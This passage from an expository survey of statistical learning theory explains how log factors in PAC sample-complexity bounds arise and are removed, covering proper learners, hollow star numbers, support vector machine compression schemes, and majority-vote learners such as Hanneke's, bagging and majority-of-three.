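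A closely related quantity, the dual Helly number, is the smallest k such that any set of labelled points that no hypothesis fits contains k or fewer points that no hypothesis fits. It is named after Eduard Helly's 1923 theorem that any finite collection of convex sets in the plane with no common point includes three or fewer with no common point. The dual Helly number equals the hollow star number for every finite class, and more generally whenever the dual Helly number is finite. The two can differ for infinite classes. For example, bounded intervals have an infinite dual Helly number, because no bounded interval fits if every real number is labelled positive, but one fits any finite part of that labelling. Adding the limiting cases, such as unbounded and empty intervals, reduces the dual Helly number to 3.

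### Lower bounds for every proper learner

Any hollow star set gives a hard problem. Choose one of its k points at random, let the target be the hypothesis that flips the label of that point, and give the point probability zero. A proper learner cannot return the centre, so its hypothesis must differ from the centre somewhere. Unless it differs only at the secret point, it is wrong on a point that the distribution does produce. The learner therefore has to see nearly all the other points first. Bousquet and colleagues conclude that for ε ≤ 1/k, where k is the hollow star number, every proper learner needs at least on the order of

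(d + log(k) + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. If k is infinite, the sample size must be of order log(1/ε)/ε or more for a sequence of error levels tending to zero.

In this bound the logarithm stands beside d. To multiply it by d, they built a particular class for each d. For d ≥ 2, the points form rows of every length. Each hypothesis singles out one row, labels exactly d − 1 of its points positive and the rest of the row negative, and labels everything outside the row positive. The target's row has about (d − 1)/(4ε) negative points, each with probability 4ε/(d − 1), while its positive points have probability zero. The learner soon knows the row, but it must still label d − 1 of its points positive, and if more than a quarter of these choices are wrong its error exceeds ε. Since the class has rows of every length, it is hard at every small ε, and every proper learner needs on the order of

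(d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. The general upper bound for consistent learners has the same form, so on this class even the best proper learner improves on the worst consistent one by at most a constant factor.

Bousquet and colleagues call this result essentially folklore. Several people had derived it from a 2014 argument by Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz about problems with more than two labels. With infinitely many labels, some classes are learnable but not by any proper learner. With two labels, requiring the learner to be proper increases the number of examples needed by at most a factor of order log(1/ε), because ERM is a proper learner.

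The lower bound carries over when the learner must do well on every distribution close to the one that generated the data. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, measure closeness with a family of divergences that includes a version of chi-squared. For a chi-squared ball of fixed size, the best learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples in the realizable case. For some classes, a proper learner needs an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the d term.

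A logarithmic factor also appears in online learning, where the learner commits to a hypothesis before each example and an adversary chooses the examples, when each hypothesis marks a single point as positive. Chase and Mehalel (2026), in *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, compare two proper strategies over T rounds, with about T/ln T points and every label negative. A learner that marks a random point each time errs with probability ln(T)/T per round, and so makes about ln T mistakes in total. A learner that marks a random unseen point does well at first but errs more often as the unseen points run out, and its total is also of order ln T. For T = 10,000, the totals are about 9.2 and 6.6. An improper learner that predicts negative until it sees a positive label makes at most one mistake. Chase and Mehalel prove that for every class a randomised proper learner can keep its expected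 mistakes to order L·log T, where L is the Littlestone dimension, and that some classes require this many.

### Projecting a vote back into the class

When the hollow star number is small, a proper learner can often avoid the growing logarithm. Bousquet and colleagues start from Hanneke's optimal learner, which takes a majority vote of hypotheses trained on overlapping parts of the sample. This vote may fall outside the class. For example, the majority vote of the intervals from 0 to 10, from 0 to 2 and from 8 to 10 is the union of the last two, which is not a single interval.

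The remedy is to follow the vote only where it is nearly unanimous. Suppose the dual Helly number is k, and take all the points where fewer than 1/k of the voters disagree with the majority. Some hypothesis in the class agrees with the majority on all of these points. Otherwise, there would be a set of at most k of them whose majority labels no hypothesis in the class fits. But fewer than 1/k of the voters disagree with the majority on each point, so at least one voter, which is itself in the class, agrees with the majority on the whole set.

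For intervals k is 3, so the learner uses four voters. If the fourth voter in the example is a second copy of the interval from 0 to 10, three of the four agree on each of the two outer pieces. Between those pieces the vote is tied two to two and imposes no condition, so the learner can return the interval from 0 to 10.

The full algorithm sets aside the first half of the sample and draws k + 1 random subsamples from the rest. For each subsample, it calls itself recursively on the first half to train a voter that is guaranteed to fit that subsample too. It then projects the vote. With k + 1 voters, a single dissenter is less than 1/k of the vote, so the projected hypothesis can be wrong only where at least two voters are wrong.

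It remains to show that two voters rarely make the same mistake. If the first voter errs on a region of probability q, the second has been trained on a number of examples proportional to q·n that fall in this region and that the first voter did not see. The general bound for consistent learners then limits the second voter's error inside the region. As in the proof for shrinking error regions, q is already of order 1/n by induction, so the number of examples inside the logarithm does not grow with n. Adding up the pairs of voters gives a sample size of order

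k²·(d·log(k) + log(1/δ))/ε.

The returned hypothesis may make mistakes on the training data. A variant avoids this by cutting the sample into k + 1 blocks and training each voter on all blocks but one. Each training example is then missing from only one voter's data, so at most one voter gets it wrong and the projection labels it correctly. This adds another factor of k to the error bound. For such classes, the version space therefore always contains a hypothesis whose error bound lacks the growing logarithm, and the learner can find it by this procedure.

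Both results are mainly of theoretical interest because their constants are so large. The proof uses a constant of 2^17, so for intervals and δ = 0.05 the error bound stays above 1 until n reaches about 6 million. Even without that constant, k²·ln(k) is 9.9 for intervals, so the bound improves on the one with the ln(1/ε) factor only when ε is below about 0.00005.

The algorithm needs only the projection. Bousquet and colleagues define the projection number as the smallest k ≥ 2 for which the projection always exists. This number lies between the hollow star number and the dual Helly number. For thresholds it is 2, because the majority vote of any thresholds is their median or lies between the two middle ones.

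### What the bounds leave open

For a finite hollow star number k, the upper bound multiplies d by k²·log(k), while the lower bound for all classes only adds log(k) to d. For half-spaces, k is d + 1. Ignoring the dependence on δ, the upper bound for the projection algorithm is then on the order of d³·log(d)/ε examples, but the support vector machine, which is also a proper learner, needs only d/ε. The closure algorithm also needs fewer examples than the projection bound on intersection-closed classes.

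For infinite classes, the projection may not exist even when the hollow star number is small. Consider the class whose hypotheses each label exactly one whole number positive. Its hollow star number is 2, because some hypothesis fits any finite set of negative points by labeling another number positive. But when many different hypotheses vote, almost all of them vote negative at every number, and no hypothesis in the class is negative everywhere, so the projection number is infinite. The upper bound then gives no guarantee, and the lower bound contains no logarithm.

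In this case a proper learner can avoid the logarithm. If it has seen only negative examples, it marks the number just after the largest one. Once it sees a positive example, it knows the target. This works because there are infinitely many numbers; with only 1,001, the learner would eventually run out of numbers it can safely mark. To bound its error, take n + 1 examples and set each aside in turn. The learner can be wrong only when the one set aside is the only positive example or, if all are negative, the only copy of the largest. Its average error is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). Bousquet and colleagues prove that on the order of log(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. They asked whether the hollow star number, together with d, determines the best proper sample size for every class.

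### What a proper learner reveals about its data

The lower bound for proper learners also settled a question in information theory. Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed measuring how much a learner's output reveals about its training set. In their setup, n pairs of examples are drawn, and a coin toss for each pair decides which example the learner receives. Their measure, conditional mutual information, is the number of bits that the learner's hypothesis reveals about the coin tosses to someone who knows all the pairs. It is at most n.

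If a consistent learner's hypothesis mislabels one example of a pair, that example cannot have been in the training set, so the mistake reveals that pair's coin flip. The average number of such mistakes on the n examples left out is n times the learner's average error, so that error is at most the number of revealed bits divided by n.

Steinke and Zakynthinou showed that every class has a consistent learner whose revealed information is at most d·log n + 2, and conjectured that order d was possible for proper learners. *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes* (Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) refuted the conjecture. The example with single marked points already shows the failure for consistent proper learners. With 1,000 equally likely points besides the target's and 5,000 examples, the average error is 0.00085, which implies that the learner reveals at least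 4.3 bits. With a million points and 11.9 million examples, it reveals at least 10.2 bits. The VC dimension is 1 in both cases, so no function of d alone can bound the information.

The proof also covers proper learners that make on the order of d training mistakes. If the revealed information were bounded by a function of d, the average error would be at most a constant divided by n, and by Markov's inequality a number of examples proportional to 1/(εδ) would be enough. For a fixed δ this grows like 1/ε, but every proper learner needs on the order of log(1/ε)/ε examples on the class with rows of points.

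*Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) shows when a bound without log n is possible. If the star number s is finite and n is at least s, even publishing the entire version space reveals at most 2s bits, which is 4 bits for thresholds. A learner that chooses its hypothesis using only the version space reveals no more than that. A learner without this restriction can encode its training set in the far decimal places of a threshold and so reveal nearly everything. If the star number is infinite, publishing the version space can reveal a number of bits proportional to n.

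## Half-spaces: an arbitrary separator against the maximum-margin one

A half-space in p dimensions labels the points on one side of a flat boundary (a line when p = 2) positive and the points on the other side negative. The class of half-spaces has VC dimension d = p + 1 and a hollow star number of only p + 2, so a learner that must return a half-space may be able to avoid the log factor, depending on which perfect separator it returns.

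### Cutting off unseen points

A line can cut off any one of N points on a circle from the others. If the points are equally likely and the target labels them all positive, a consistent learner that cuts off an unseen point has an error of order ln(n)/n, by the coupon collector argument. For the error to grow with p as well, the learner must be able to cut off several unseen points at once.

Points on the moment curve allow this. These are the points (t, t², …, t^p) for different numbers t. Choose any m of them, with m at most p/2, and consider the polynomial

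(t − t₁)²·(t − t₂)²·…·(t − t_m)² − c.

If c is positive and small enough, the polynomial is negative at the chosen points and positive at all the others. Its degree, 2m, is at most p, so it is a constant plus a weighted sum of t, t², …, t^p, which are the coordinates of the point. A half-space therefore separates the chosen points from the rest. This means half-spaces produce every pattern with at most ⌊p/2⌋ negative points, where ⌊p/2⌋ is p/2 rounded down. The calculation for sets of at most d points then carries over with ⌊p/2⌋ in place of d.

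For p = 10, a half-space can cut off any five points on the curve. With 1,905 points and n = 10,000 examples, about ten points are unseen on average, and at least five are unseen about 97% of the time. When they are, the worst consistent separator has error 5/1,905, or 0.0026, compared with 0.0011 for d/n. The general bound for consistent learners gives 0.028 with δ = 0.05, about eleven times the separator's error.

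Most of that gap comes from constants. As n grows, the worst error on the moment curve approaches ⌊p/2⌋·ln(n)/n, while the sharpest version of the general bound, which uses a much larger imaginary sample, approaches (p + 1)·ln(n)/n. The ratio is 3 in the plane, 2.2 for p = 10 and close to 2 in high dimensions. No arrangement of points lets half-spaces cut off every group of up to ⌊p/2⌋ + 1 points. By Radon's theorem, any p + 2 points split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. The smaller group has at most ⌊p/2⌋ + 1 points, and no half-space can separate it from the rest.

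Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, prove the lower bound with circles instead. For even p, they place points on p/2 circles, each in its own pair of coordinates, and let the half-space cut off one point from each circle. The direction perpendicular to the boundary combines the directions of the chosen points, and each circle is affected only by its own pair of coordinates. With five circles of 381 points and 10,000 examples, about 86% of the circles have an unseen point that a learner can mislabel, so its average error is 0.0023. Their theorem guarantees an error of at least p·ln(n/p)/(144n) with probability at least 1/15. This bound is only 0.00005 in the example, but it has the same order as the upper bound for every p and n.

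The logarithm also appears for half-spaces that make some training mistakes. For a wide range of error levels τ, there is a distribution on which some half-space with true error τ has a training error below τ by a constant times sqrt(τ·p·ln(1/τ)/n). The logarithm in the localised version of uniform convergence is therefore necessary for half-spaces too.

Lines through a fixed point in the plane are an exception, because the learner can only rotate the boundary. Rotating it further in the same direction adds new mistakes to the old ones, as with thresholds, so every consistent separator has error at most ln(2/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For such lines with training mistakes, Kontorovich and Larsen obtain a gap without a logarithm at each error level, but a guarantee for all levels at once needs an extra ln ln n, which they prove is unavoidable. The exception does not extend to three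 dimensions, because if the third coordinate of every example is 1, planes through the origin label the examples exactly as arbitrary lines label points in the plane.

### The widest margin

The support vector machine returns the separator whose distance to the nearest training point is largest. This separator perpendicularly bisects the shortest segment between the convex hull of the positive points and the convex hull of the negative points.

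At most p + 1 training points determine the maximum-margin separator. The shortest segment between the convex hulls of the two classes joins a weighted average of positive points to a weighted average of negative points, and all the points with non-zero weight lie on the two edges of the margin. The weights must satisfy one equation for each of the segment's p coordinates, and two more because the weights in each class add up to 1. One of these p + 2 equations is redundant, since all points on one edge are the same distance from the other edge. If p + 1 linear equations have a non-negative solution, they have one with at most p + 1 non-zero values. In the plane, the separator typically depends on two points from one class and one from the other.

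Deleting any training point other than these p + 1 leaves the maximum-margin separator unchanged. Deleting points cannot reduce the maximum margin, and the p + 1 points alone limit it to its current width. The current separator still achieves that width, and the maximum-margin separator is unique. If all training labels are the same, the learner returns that label everywhere, and a single example is enough to record it.

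This gives a short bound on the expected error. Draw n + 1 examples, set one aside at random and train on the other n. If the example set aside is not one of the p + 1 that determine the separator for the whole set, training without it gives the same separator, which labels it correctly. The learner can therefore be wrong for at most p + 1 of the n + 1 choices, and its expected error is at most

(p + 1)/(n + 1).

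The support vector machine's bound on expected error, d/(n + 1) with d = p + 1, is 0.0011 for p = 10 and n = 10,000. The strategy of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has the same bound, but it can return a function outside the class. Long and Long (2020), in *On the Complexity of Proper Distribution-Free Learning of Linear Classifiers*, prove that no proper learner can guarantee an expected error below about p/n for large n. When p = 10 and n is large, the support vector machine's worst-case expected error is therefore within a factor of about 1.1 of the best a proper learner can achieve.

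The bound on the expected error dates to 1966, according to a note by Alexey Chervonenkis cited by Bousquet and colleagues, two years before Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced their uniform law of large numbers. In their 1974 book, they give the leave-one-out argument and essentially ask whether the support vector machine also achieves the optimal rate with high probability, a question that stayed open until 2020. Applying Markov's inequality to the expected error gives a bound of only (p + 1)/(nδ), which is 0.022 in the example. The argument for the closure algorithm does not help, because a new example can tilt the separator and cause mistakes where it was right before.

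### Testing half the blocks against the other half

Bousquet and colleagues answered it with a bound for stable compression schemes. A compression scheme of size k selects at most k training examples and reconstructs from them a hypothesis that fits the whole sample. It is stable if deleting any example that it did not select leaves the selection unchanged. The support vector machine is a stable scheme of size p + 1. For any stable scheme of size k and n > 2k, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, less than

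(2/(n − 2k))·(k·ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

The proof splits the sample into 2k blocks of nearly equal size and, for every choice of k blocks, treats those as training data and the rest as test data. The test examples are independent of the training data, so a hypothesis with error above ε classifies all T test examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^T. T is always more than (n − 2k)/2.

These tests are used only in the proof. The k examples that the learner's scheme selects from the full sample lie in at most k blocks, so some choice of blocks contains them all. By stability, training on those blocks gives the hypothesis that the learner returns, which passes the test because it fits the full sample. So if the returned hypothesis has error above ε, at least one of the imagined training runs produced a bad hypothesis that passed. There are fewer than 4^k choices of blocks, so this has probability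 at most 4^k·e^(−εT). Setting that expression equal to δ gives the error bound.

For p = 10 and n = 10,000, there are 22 blocks of 454 or 455 examples, and 705,432 ways to choose eleven of them. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0037 for the maximum-margin separator and 0.028 for an arbitrary consistent one. More examples make the blocks larger without adding to the number of choices, so the maximum-margin bound has no logarithm of n.

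### Why ordinary compression schemes keep the logarithm

Without stability, training on the blocks that contain the selected examples may lead to a different selection and a different hypothesis. The proof then has to consider every set of k examples that the scheme might select. There are at most (en/k)^k sets of at most k examples, and each reconstructed hypothesis has at least n − k examples left to test it. The error is therefore at most

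(k·ln(en/k) + ln(1/δ))/(n − k).

This argument goes back to a 1986 manuscript by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. Sally Floyd and Warmuth showed in 1995 that the logarithm is necessary for some schemes.

A simple case shows how the logarithmic factor arises. Let 1,000 equally likely points lie around a circle, let each hypothesis mark one point or none, and let the target mark none. While some point is unseen, the learner selects a seen point whose clockwise neighbour is unseen, and marks that neighbour. It can reconstruct its hypothesis from this single example, so the scheme has size 1. But its error stays at 0.001 until it has seen every point, as in the coupon collector's problem. The scheme is not stable, because when several seen points have unseen clockwise neighbours, the learner needs a rule for choosing among them, such as taking the first in a fixed order. Deleting an example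 that comes earlier in that order can then leave its point unseen and change the selection.

By contrast, the learner that marks the whole number just after the largest one seen is stable, because deleting any smaller number does not change the largest.

The bound for stable schemes also improves earlier results. The closure algorithm for intersection-closed classes is a stable scheme of size d, so its error is at most 0.0034 for d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. This is about an eighth of Hanneke's bound and does not require Auer and Ortner's condition on the spanning sets. Bousquet and colleagues also apply the bound to maximum classes, which produce as many patterns as the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows on every finite set of at least d points. These classes have a stable scheme of size d that returns a member of the class. A class with an infinite hollow star number has no stable scheme of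 bounded size that does this, because such a scheme would contradict the lower bound for proper learners.

### Counting the examples that mattered

The maximum-margin separator often depends on fewer than p + 1 examples, and the learner can count them after training. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) extends the bound to cases where the number of selected examples, k, depends on the data. Campi and Garatti's *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) gives a sharper version, computed by solving an equation numerically. As n grows, this bound approaches k/n.

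The table shows bounds for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The last row assumes that the separator depends on exactly p + 1 examples.

| Bound on the error | p = 2 | p = 10 | p = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any consistent separator | 0.0096 | 0.028 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary compression scheme of size p + 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0089 | 0.057 |
| Stable compression scheme of size p + 1 | 0.0014 | 0.0037 | 0.029 |
| Campi and Garatti | 0.0011 | 0.0023 | 0.0135 |

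If a separator in ten dimensions depends on only three examples, the last bound falls from 0.0023 to 0.0011. The bound also covers support vector machines that allow training mistakes, provided that k includes the misclassified examples. When k is a fixed share of n, the bound exceeds k/n by an amount of order √(ln(n)/n). *Learning by Compression* (2026) reduces this excess to order 1/√n, the rate of the law of large numbers.

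For some learners, Campi and Garatti also prove a matching lower bound, so k/n, the share of selected examples, estimates the error from both sides. The lower bound does not hold for the support vector machine, because a new example inside the margin changes the separator even when the old separator labels it correctly. As a result, k/n can be well above the error.

### Distributions for which any separator will do

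The choice of separator matters much less for some distributions. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, consider separators through the origin and distributions with mean zero whose density has a concave logarithm. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on convex sets are examples. For p ≥ 4 and ε < 1/4, they prove that every consistent separator has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ after a constant times

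(p + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. They also prove that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor for any such distribution that does not lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

Two nearby separators disagree almost only near their boundaries. When a log-concave distribution is rescaled to have variance 1 in every direction, two separators at a small angle α disagree on a double wedge whose probability is proportional to α. A point in this wedge can be far from a boundary only if it is far from the origin, where the distribution has little probability. For a Gaussian distribution, a band extending 3α to each side of either boundary contains about 99% of the disagreement.

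Suppose that all separators consistent with the data so far have error at most r. They all lie within an angle of order r of each other, so nearly all their mistakes fall in a band of probability of order r. To halve the error, it is enough to bring the error rate inside the band below a fixed constant. By the general bound for consistent learners, this takes on the order of p + log(1/δ) examples in the band, because the log(1/ε) factor is constant when the target error ε is constant. A fraction of about r of all examples falls in the band, so the halving takes on the order of (p + log(1/δ))/r examples. This number doubles at each stage, so the last stage accounts for about half of the total. Balcan and Long give the later stages larger shares of δ, so dividing δ among the stages doesn't add a logarithmic factor either.

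Applying the same argument to the whole region of disagreement would leave a factor of order log p. In high dimensions a typical point lies about √p from the origin, so tilting the boundary towards it by an angle r can change its label even if it is r·√p from the boundary. The region where some consistent separator is wrong is therefore about √p times as large as the region where any single one is wrong. The version of Hanneke's bound that uses a smaller region, mentioned earlier, avoids the log p factor and recovers Balcan and Long's result.

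The conditions on the mean and the origin exclude the cases in which an arbitrary separator can have a large error. Suppose the examples are uniform on a disc, the boundary can be any line, and the target labels the whole disc positive. A consistent line can then cut off any cap at the edge that contains no training point. With 10,000 examples, the disc has room for about 27 separate caps of probability 0.00033, and on average one of them is empty, which gives an error of about 3.3/n. With a million examples, the same calculation gives 4.7/n, so the logarithmic factor remains even though the distribution is smooth and log-concave.

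## Majority votes of consistent hypotheses

The consistent learners that avoid the log factor each rely on some structure in the class, such as a smallest consistent region or a widest margin. A majority vote avoids the factor for every class of finite VC dimension, and the voters can come from any consistent learner, including one that incurs the log factor on its own.

In the earlier example, the hypotheses are the sets of at most 10 of 1,000 equally likely points, and the target marks none. After 3,912 examples, a learner that marks ten unseen points has error 0.01, about four times d/n. A majority-vote learner instead splits the examples into three blocks of 1,304, runs the original learner on each block, and labels a point positive only if at least two of the three hypotheses do. Each hypothesis still has error 0.01. But about 271 points are missing from each block, and if the original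 learner picks its ten at random from these, two hypotheses rarely pick the same point. The vote has an average error of 0.0003.

A learner that always marks the first ten unseen points in a fixed order makes the hypotheses agree more often, and the vote's average error rises to about 0.006. It cannot rise much further. Let p(x) be the probability that a hypothesis trained on m examples marks the point x, and P(x) the probability of x itself. The hypothesis can mark x only if x is missing from its block, so p(x) is at most e^(−m·P(x)), and P(x)·p(x) is at most 1/(em). Two independent hypotheses both mark x with probability p(x)². The region where both are wrong therefore has average probability

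Σ P(x)·p(x)² ≤ (1/(em))·Σ p(x) ≤ d/(em),

because a hypothesis marks at most d points. With three pairs of hypotheses and m = n/3, the vote's average error is at most 3.3·d/n, whatever the distribution and however the learner chooses its marks.

### Predicting one label at a time

Before anyone analysed such votes, the main candidate for an optimal learner was Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's strategy for predicting one missing label, usually called the one-inclusion graph algorithm. The name refers to a graph of the patterns on the n + 1 points, with an edge between any two that differ at a single point. The strategy chooses between two such patterns by directing the edge towards the one it predicts. No part of the graph has more than d edges per pattern, so we can direct the edges so that at most d leave any pattern, which gives the expected error of d/(n + 1).

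Many choices of directions respect this limit, and some of them fail badly on a few training sets. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used this to refute Warmuth's conjecture in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022). In a simplified version of their example, each hypothesis marks at most one whole number from 1 to 2n, and the target marks none. The training set consists of n different numbers chosen uniformly at random. On any n + 1 numbers, the empty pattern has an edge to each pattern with a single mark, and one of these edges may point away from it. So in each set of n + 1 numbers, the algorithm may label one number positive even though the other n are negative.

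Suppose it picks the number whose removal leaves a sum divisible by 2n + 1. At most one number in the set has this property. But if the sum of the training set is divisible by 2n + 1, every unseen number has this property when it arrives as the new point, and the algorithm is wrong on all of them, which make up half of the distribution. For n = 500, this happens for about one training set in 1,001. At that failure probability, a learner that matched the lower bound would have an error of about 0.016, ignoring constants, instead of 0.5.

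Aden-Ali and colleagues prove that, for every class with an infinite star number on a countable domain, some choice of directions with on the order of d edges leaving any pattern has error at least a constant times d/(nδ) with probability at least δ. This holds for δ between a constant times d/n and a fixed constant. Markov's inequality already gives an upper bound of this form, so no better guarantee is possible for such a choice. The class in the example is intersection-closed, and the closure algorithm corresponds to pointing every edge at the pattern with fewer marks, which is always right here. Darnstädt's result for intersection-closed classes therefore applies to that choice of directions but not to every valid one.

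A vote repairs the algorithm. In *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023) train it on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1 and combine the predictions. Each example after the first quarter is a fresh test of the predictor trained on the examples before it, which errs with average probability at most d/(t + 1). The expected number of mistakes in these tests is about d·ln 4, whereas starting from t = 1 would give about d·ln n. The tests are on fresh examples, so few mistakes in total imply that most of the predictors have low error, and this holds with high probability. The error of the vote is at most

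9.64·(d + ln(2/δ))/n.

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.013, about half the 0.026 for an arbitrary consistent learner. Optimal guarantees that cover every class are rarely useful at this sample size. The drawback is the computation required, because the graph for these values of d and n can have about 3·10^33 patterns.

### Simon's nested samples

Voting over consistent hypotheses does not require the graph. If a fast algorithm finds one consistent hypothesis, running it a few more times adds little computation. Simon analysed a majority vote of three hypotheses, where h₁ is trained on the first third of the data, h₂ on the first two thirds and h₃ on all of it.

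Let each third contain m examples, and let q be the probability of the region where h₁ is wrong, which is at most of order d·ln(m/d)/m. As in the proof for projected votes, h₂ fits about qm fresh examples in this region, and the general bound limits its error there. The two hypotheses are therefore both wrong with probability of order

d·ln(qm/d)/m.

Because qm/d is at most of order ln(m/d), the log factor shrinks from ln(m/d) to ln ln(m/d). For m/d = 1,000, it falls from 6.9 to 1.9.

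A vote of 2K − 1 hypotheses is wrong only where at least K of them are wrong, so Simon can repeat the argument K − 1 times and apply the logarithm K times. With seven voters, the logarithm applied four times is below 2 even for a sample of 10^80 examples. But the constant in the bound grows like 4^K·√K, so adding voters does not remove the factor entirely.

The double logarithm in the bound for Simon's three-voter vote cannot be removed. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) constructs a consistent learner for unions of intervals for which this vote has error of order d·ln ln(n/d)/n with probability at least 2/3. Since h₂ is trained on all of h₁'s data, the learner can make h₂ repeat h₁'s mistakes wherever the second block has a gap. Training the voters on overlapping data gives each of them more examples, but its worst case is worse than that of training them on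 separate blocks.

### Hanneke's learner and bagging

Simon left a small gap, which Hanneke closed later in 2015 with a more elaborate overlap between the training sets. His algorithm cuts the data into four blocks S₀, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and forms three groups of voters. Voters in group i train on all of S₁, S₂ and S₃ except S_i, together with part of S₀. The algorithm chooses the parts of S₀ by cutting it into four blocks in the same way, and repeats this until only a few examples remain. As a result, no voter in group 1 trains on S₁, while every voter in the other two groups fits all of it.

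The proof is by induction on the sample size. Ignoring δ, suppose the majority of group 1 has error at most c·d/(n/4) for some constant c. At worst, about c·d of the examples in S₁ fall in the region where that majority is wrong. A voter from another group fits these examples, so it is wrong on a share of at most order ln(c)/c of the region, and the overlap, where both are wrong, has probability at most order d·ln(c)/n. Wherever the combined vote is wrong, the majority of at least one group is also wrong, and so are at least a quarter of the voters in the other two groups. The error of the combined vote is therefore at most 12 times the average overlap, which is below c·d/n for large enough c.

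Hanneke uses c = 1,800, and the full bound is

1800·(d + ln(18/δ))/(n + 1).

The error bound for the majority vote has the same form as the lower bound for all learners. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, it exceeds 1 until the sample size n reaches about 28,600. The number of hypotheses in the vote grows like n^0.79, so 16,384 examples require 2,187 hypotheses, each trained on a large part of the data.

Practitioners had been using a simpler scheme since 1996, when Leo Breiman proposed bagging. It draws random samples from the training set with replacement, trains a hypothesis on each and takes a majority vote. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging with 18·ln(2n/δ) voters also matches the lower bound up to a constant, for any consistent learner. For n = 16,384 examples and δ = 0.05, that is 242 voters. The samples can have any size between 0.02·n and n.

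Hanneke's induction does not carry over directly. One random sample of size n leaves out about 37% of the examples, so any two voters are unlikely to be wrong together. But ten such samples jointly leave out only about 0.005%, so a large group of voters has no sizeable block of examples that all of them missed. Larsen first compares the vote with an average over all possible samples. At points where more than two thirds of these samples lead to the correct label, a majority vote over a few hundred random ones is almost certainly correct. Bounding the probability of the other points takes a longer argument built on Hanneke's.

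### The average error of three independent voters

Aden-Ali and colleagues returned to three voters, this time trained on disjoint blocks of the sample, and proved that their majority vote has average error of order d/n for every class and every consistent learner. Because the three hypotheses are independent, the proof can follow the calculation for sets of at most d points.

Let each block have m = n/3 examples, and let p(x) be the probability, over the random block, that the resulting hypothesis is wrong at x. The vote is wrong only where at least two hypotheses are wrong. The blocks are independent, so two given hypotheses are both wrong at x with probability p(x)². There are three pairs, so the vote's expected error on a fresh example X is at most 3E[p(X)²].

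We need to know how often p(X) is large. Fix a number a between 0 and 1, let G be the set of points where p exceeds a, and let β be its probability. Averaged over the training data, the hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction a of G. Yet about βm of its training points fall in G, and it fits all of them. By the general bound for consistent learners, applied inside G, the fraction on which it is wrong is on average at most a constant times d·ln(βm/d)/(βm). So a is at most this quantity, and solving for β, as when we converted error into sample size, gives

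β ≤ C·d·ln(e/a)/(a·m)

for some constant C.

Since p² is the integral of 2a from a = 0 to a = p, the average of p(X)² is the integral of 2a·β over a from 0 to 1. Here β depends on a. Inserting the bound, we get at most

∫ 2a·C·d·ln(e/a)/(a·m) da = (2C·d/m)·∫ ln(e/a) da = 4C·d/m,

because ln(e/a) has integral 2 between 0 and 1. Three pairs and m = n/3 bring the vote's average error to at most 36C·d/n, which contains no logarithm of n.

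Squaring p(X) removes the logarithmic factor. A single hypothesis has average error equal to the average of p(X), which is the integral of β without the factor 2a. With the bound on β, the integrand is then proportional to ln(e/a)/a, and the integral diverges near a = 0. Cutting it off where the bound on β passes 1 still leaves logarithms of m/d. These come from points at which a hypothesis is rarely wrong. Many such points together can account for most of a single hypothesis's error, but two independent hypotheses are almost never wrong at the same one. Points with p(x) below 0.01 contribute only 3% of the integral for the vote.

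### From the average to high probability

A learner can have a small average error without a good guarantee at small δ, as the one-inclusion graph algorithm shows. For the vote of three, Aden-Ali and colleagues proved a high-probability bound with an extra factor of ln ln(min(n/d, 1/δ)) on the d term, and conjectured that a better proof would remove it. Divit Rawal and Nikita Zhivotovskiy removed the factor in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* in June 2026.

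They study powers of the overlap W, the probability of the region where two of the hypotheses are both wrong. W is random because the training data are. For a whole number q, W^q is the probability that q fresh points all land in that region. Its average equals the average of p(x₁, …, x_q)², where p(x₁, …, x_q) is the probability that one trained hypothesis is wrong at all q points.

The proof adds these points one at a time. Suppose the hypothesis is already wrong at the points so far, an event of probability π. Conditional on this event, the probability of being wrong at the next point obeys nearly the same tail bound as before, with d·ln(e/a) + ln(e/π) in place of d·ln(e/a). The new term is the price of looking only at unusual training samples. After q steps, the average of W^q is at most

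(62,400·(d + q)/m)^q.

Now take q to be ln(1/δ), rounded up. By Markov's inequality applied to W^q, W exceeds e times 62,400·(d + q)/m with probability at most e^(−q), which is at most δ. The same step works for the sum of the three overlaps, and the final theorem bounds the error of the vote by

10^7·(d + ln(1/δ))/n.

This bound has the best possible form, but its constant is too large for it to be useful as a numerical guarantee. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, it stays above 1 until n reaches 130 million, where the general bound for a single consistent hypothesis is 0.000004. The new bound becomes the smaller of the two only when n has nearly two million digits. The large constant comes from the proof, since the vote can do far better, as the bound of 3.3·d/n for sets of at most d points shows.

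Rawal first found a longer proof without AI help. To shorten it, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy repeatedly gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a brief outline, and one of the runs led to the point-by-point argument.

### What the vote gives up

The majority vote may lie outside the class, and only for some classes can it be converted back into a hypothesis in the class without a growing logarithmic factor. Training on separate thirds of the data also wastes data when the learner had no log factor to begin with. For example, when learning thresholds from uniform examples by picking the midpoint of the gap, one hypothesis trained on all the data has average error 0.5/n, while the vote of three has about 0.88/n.

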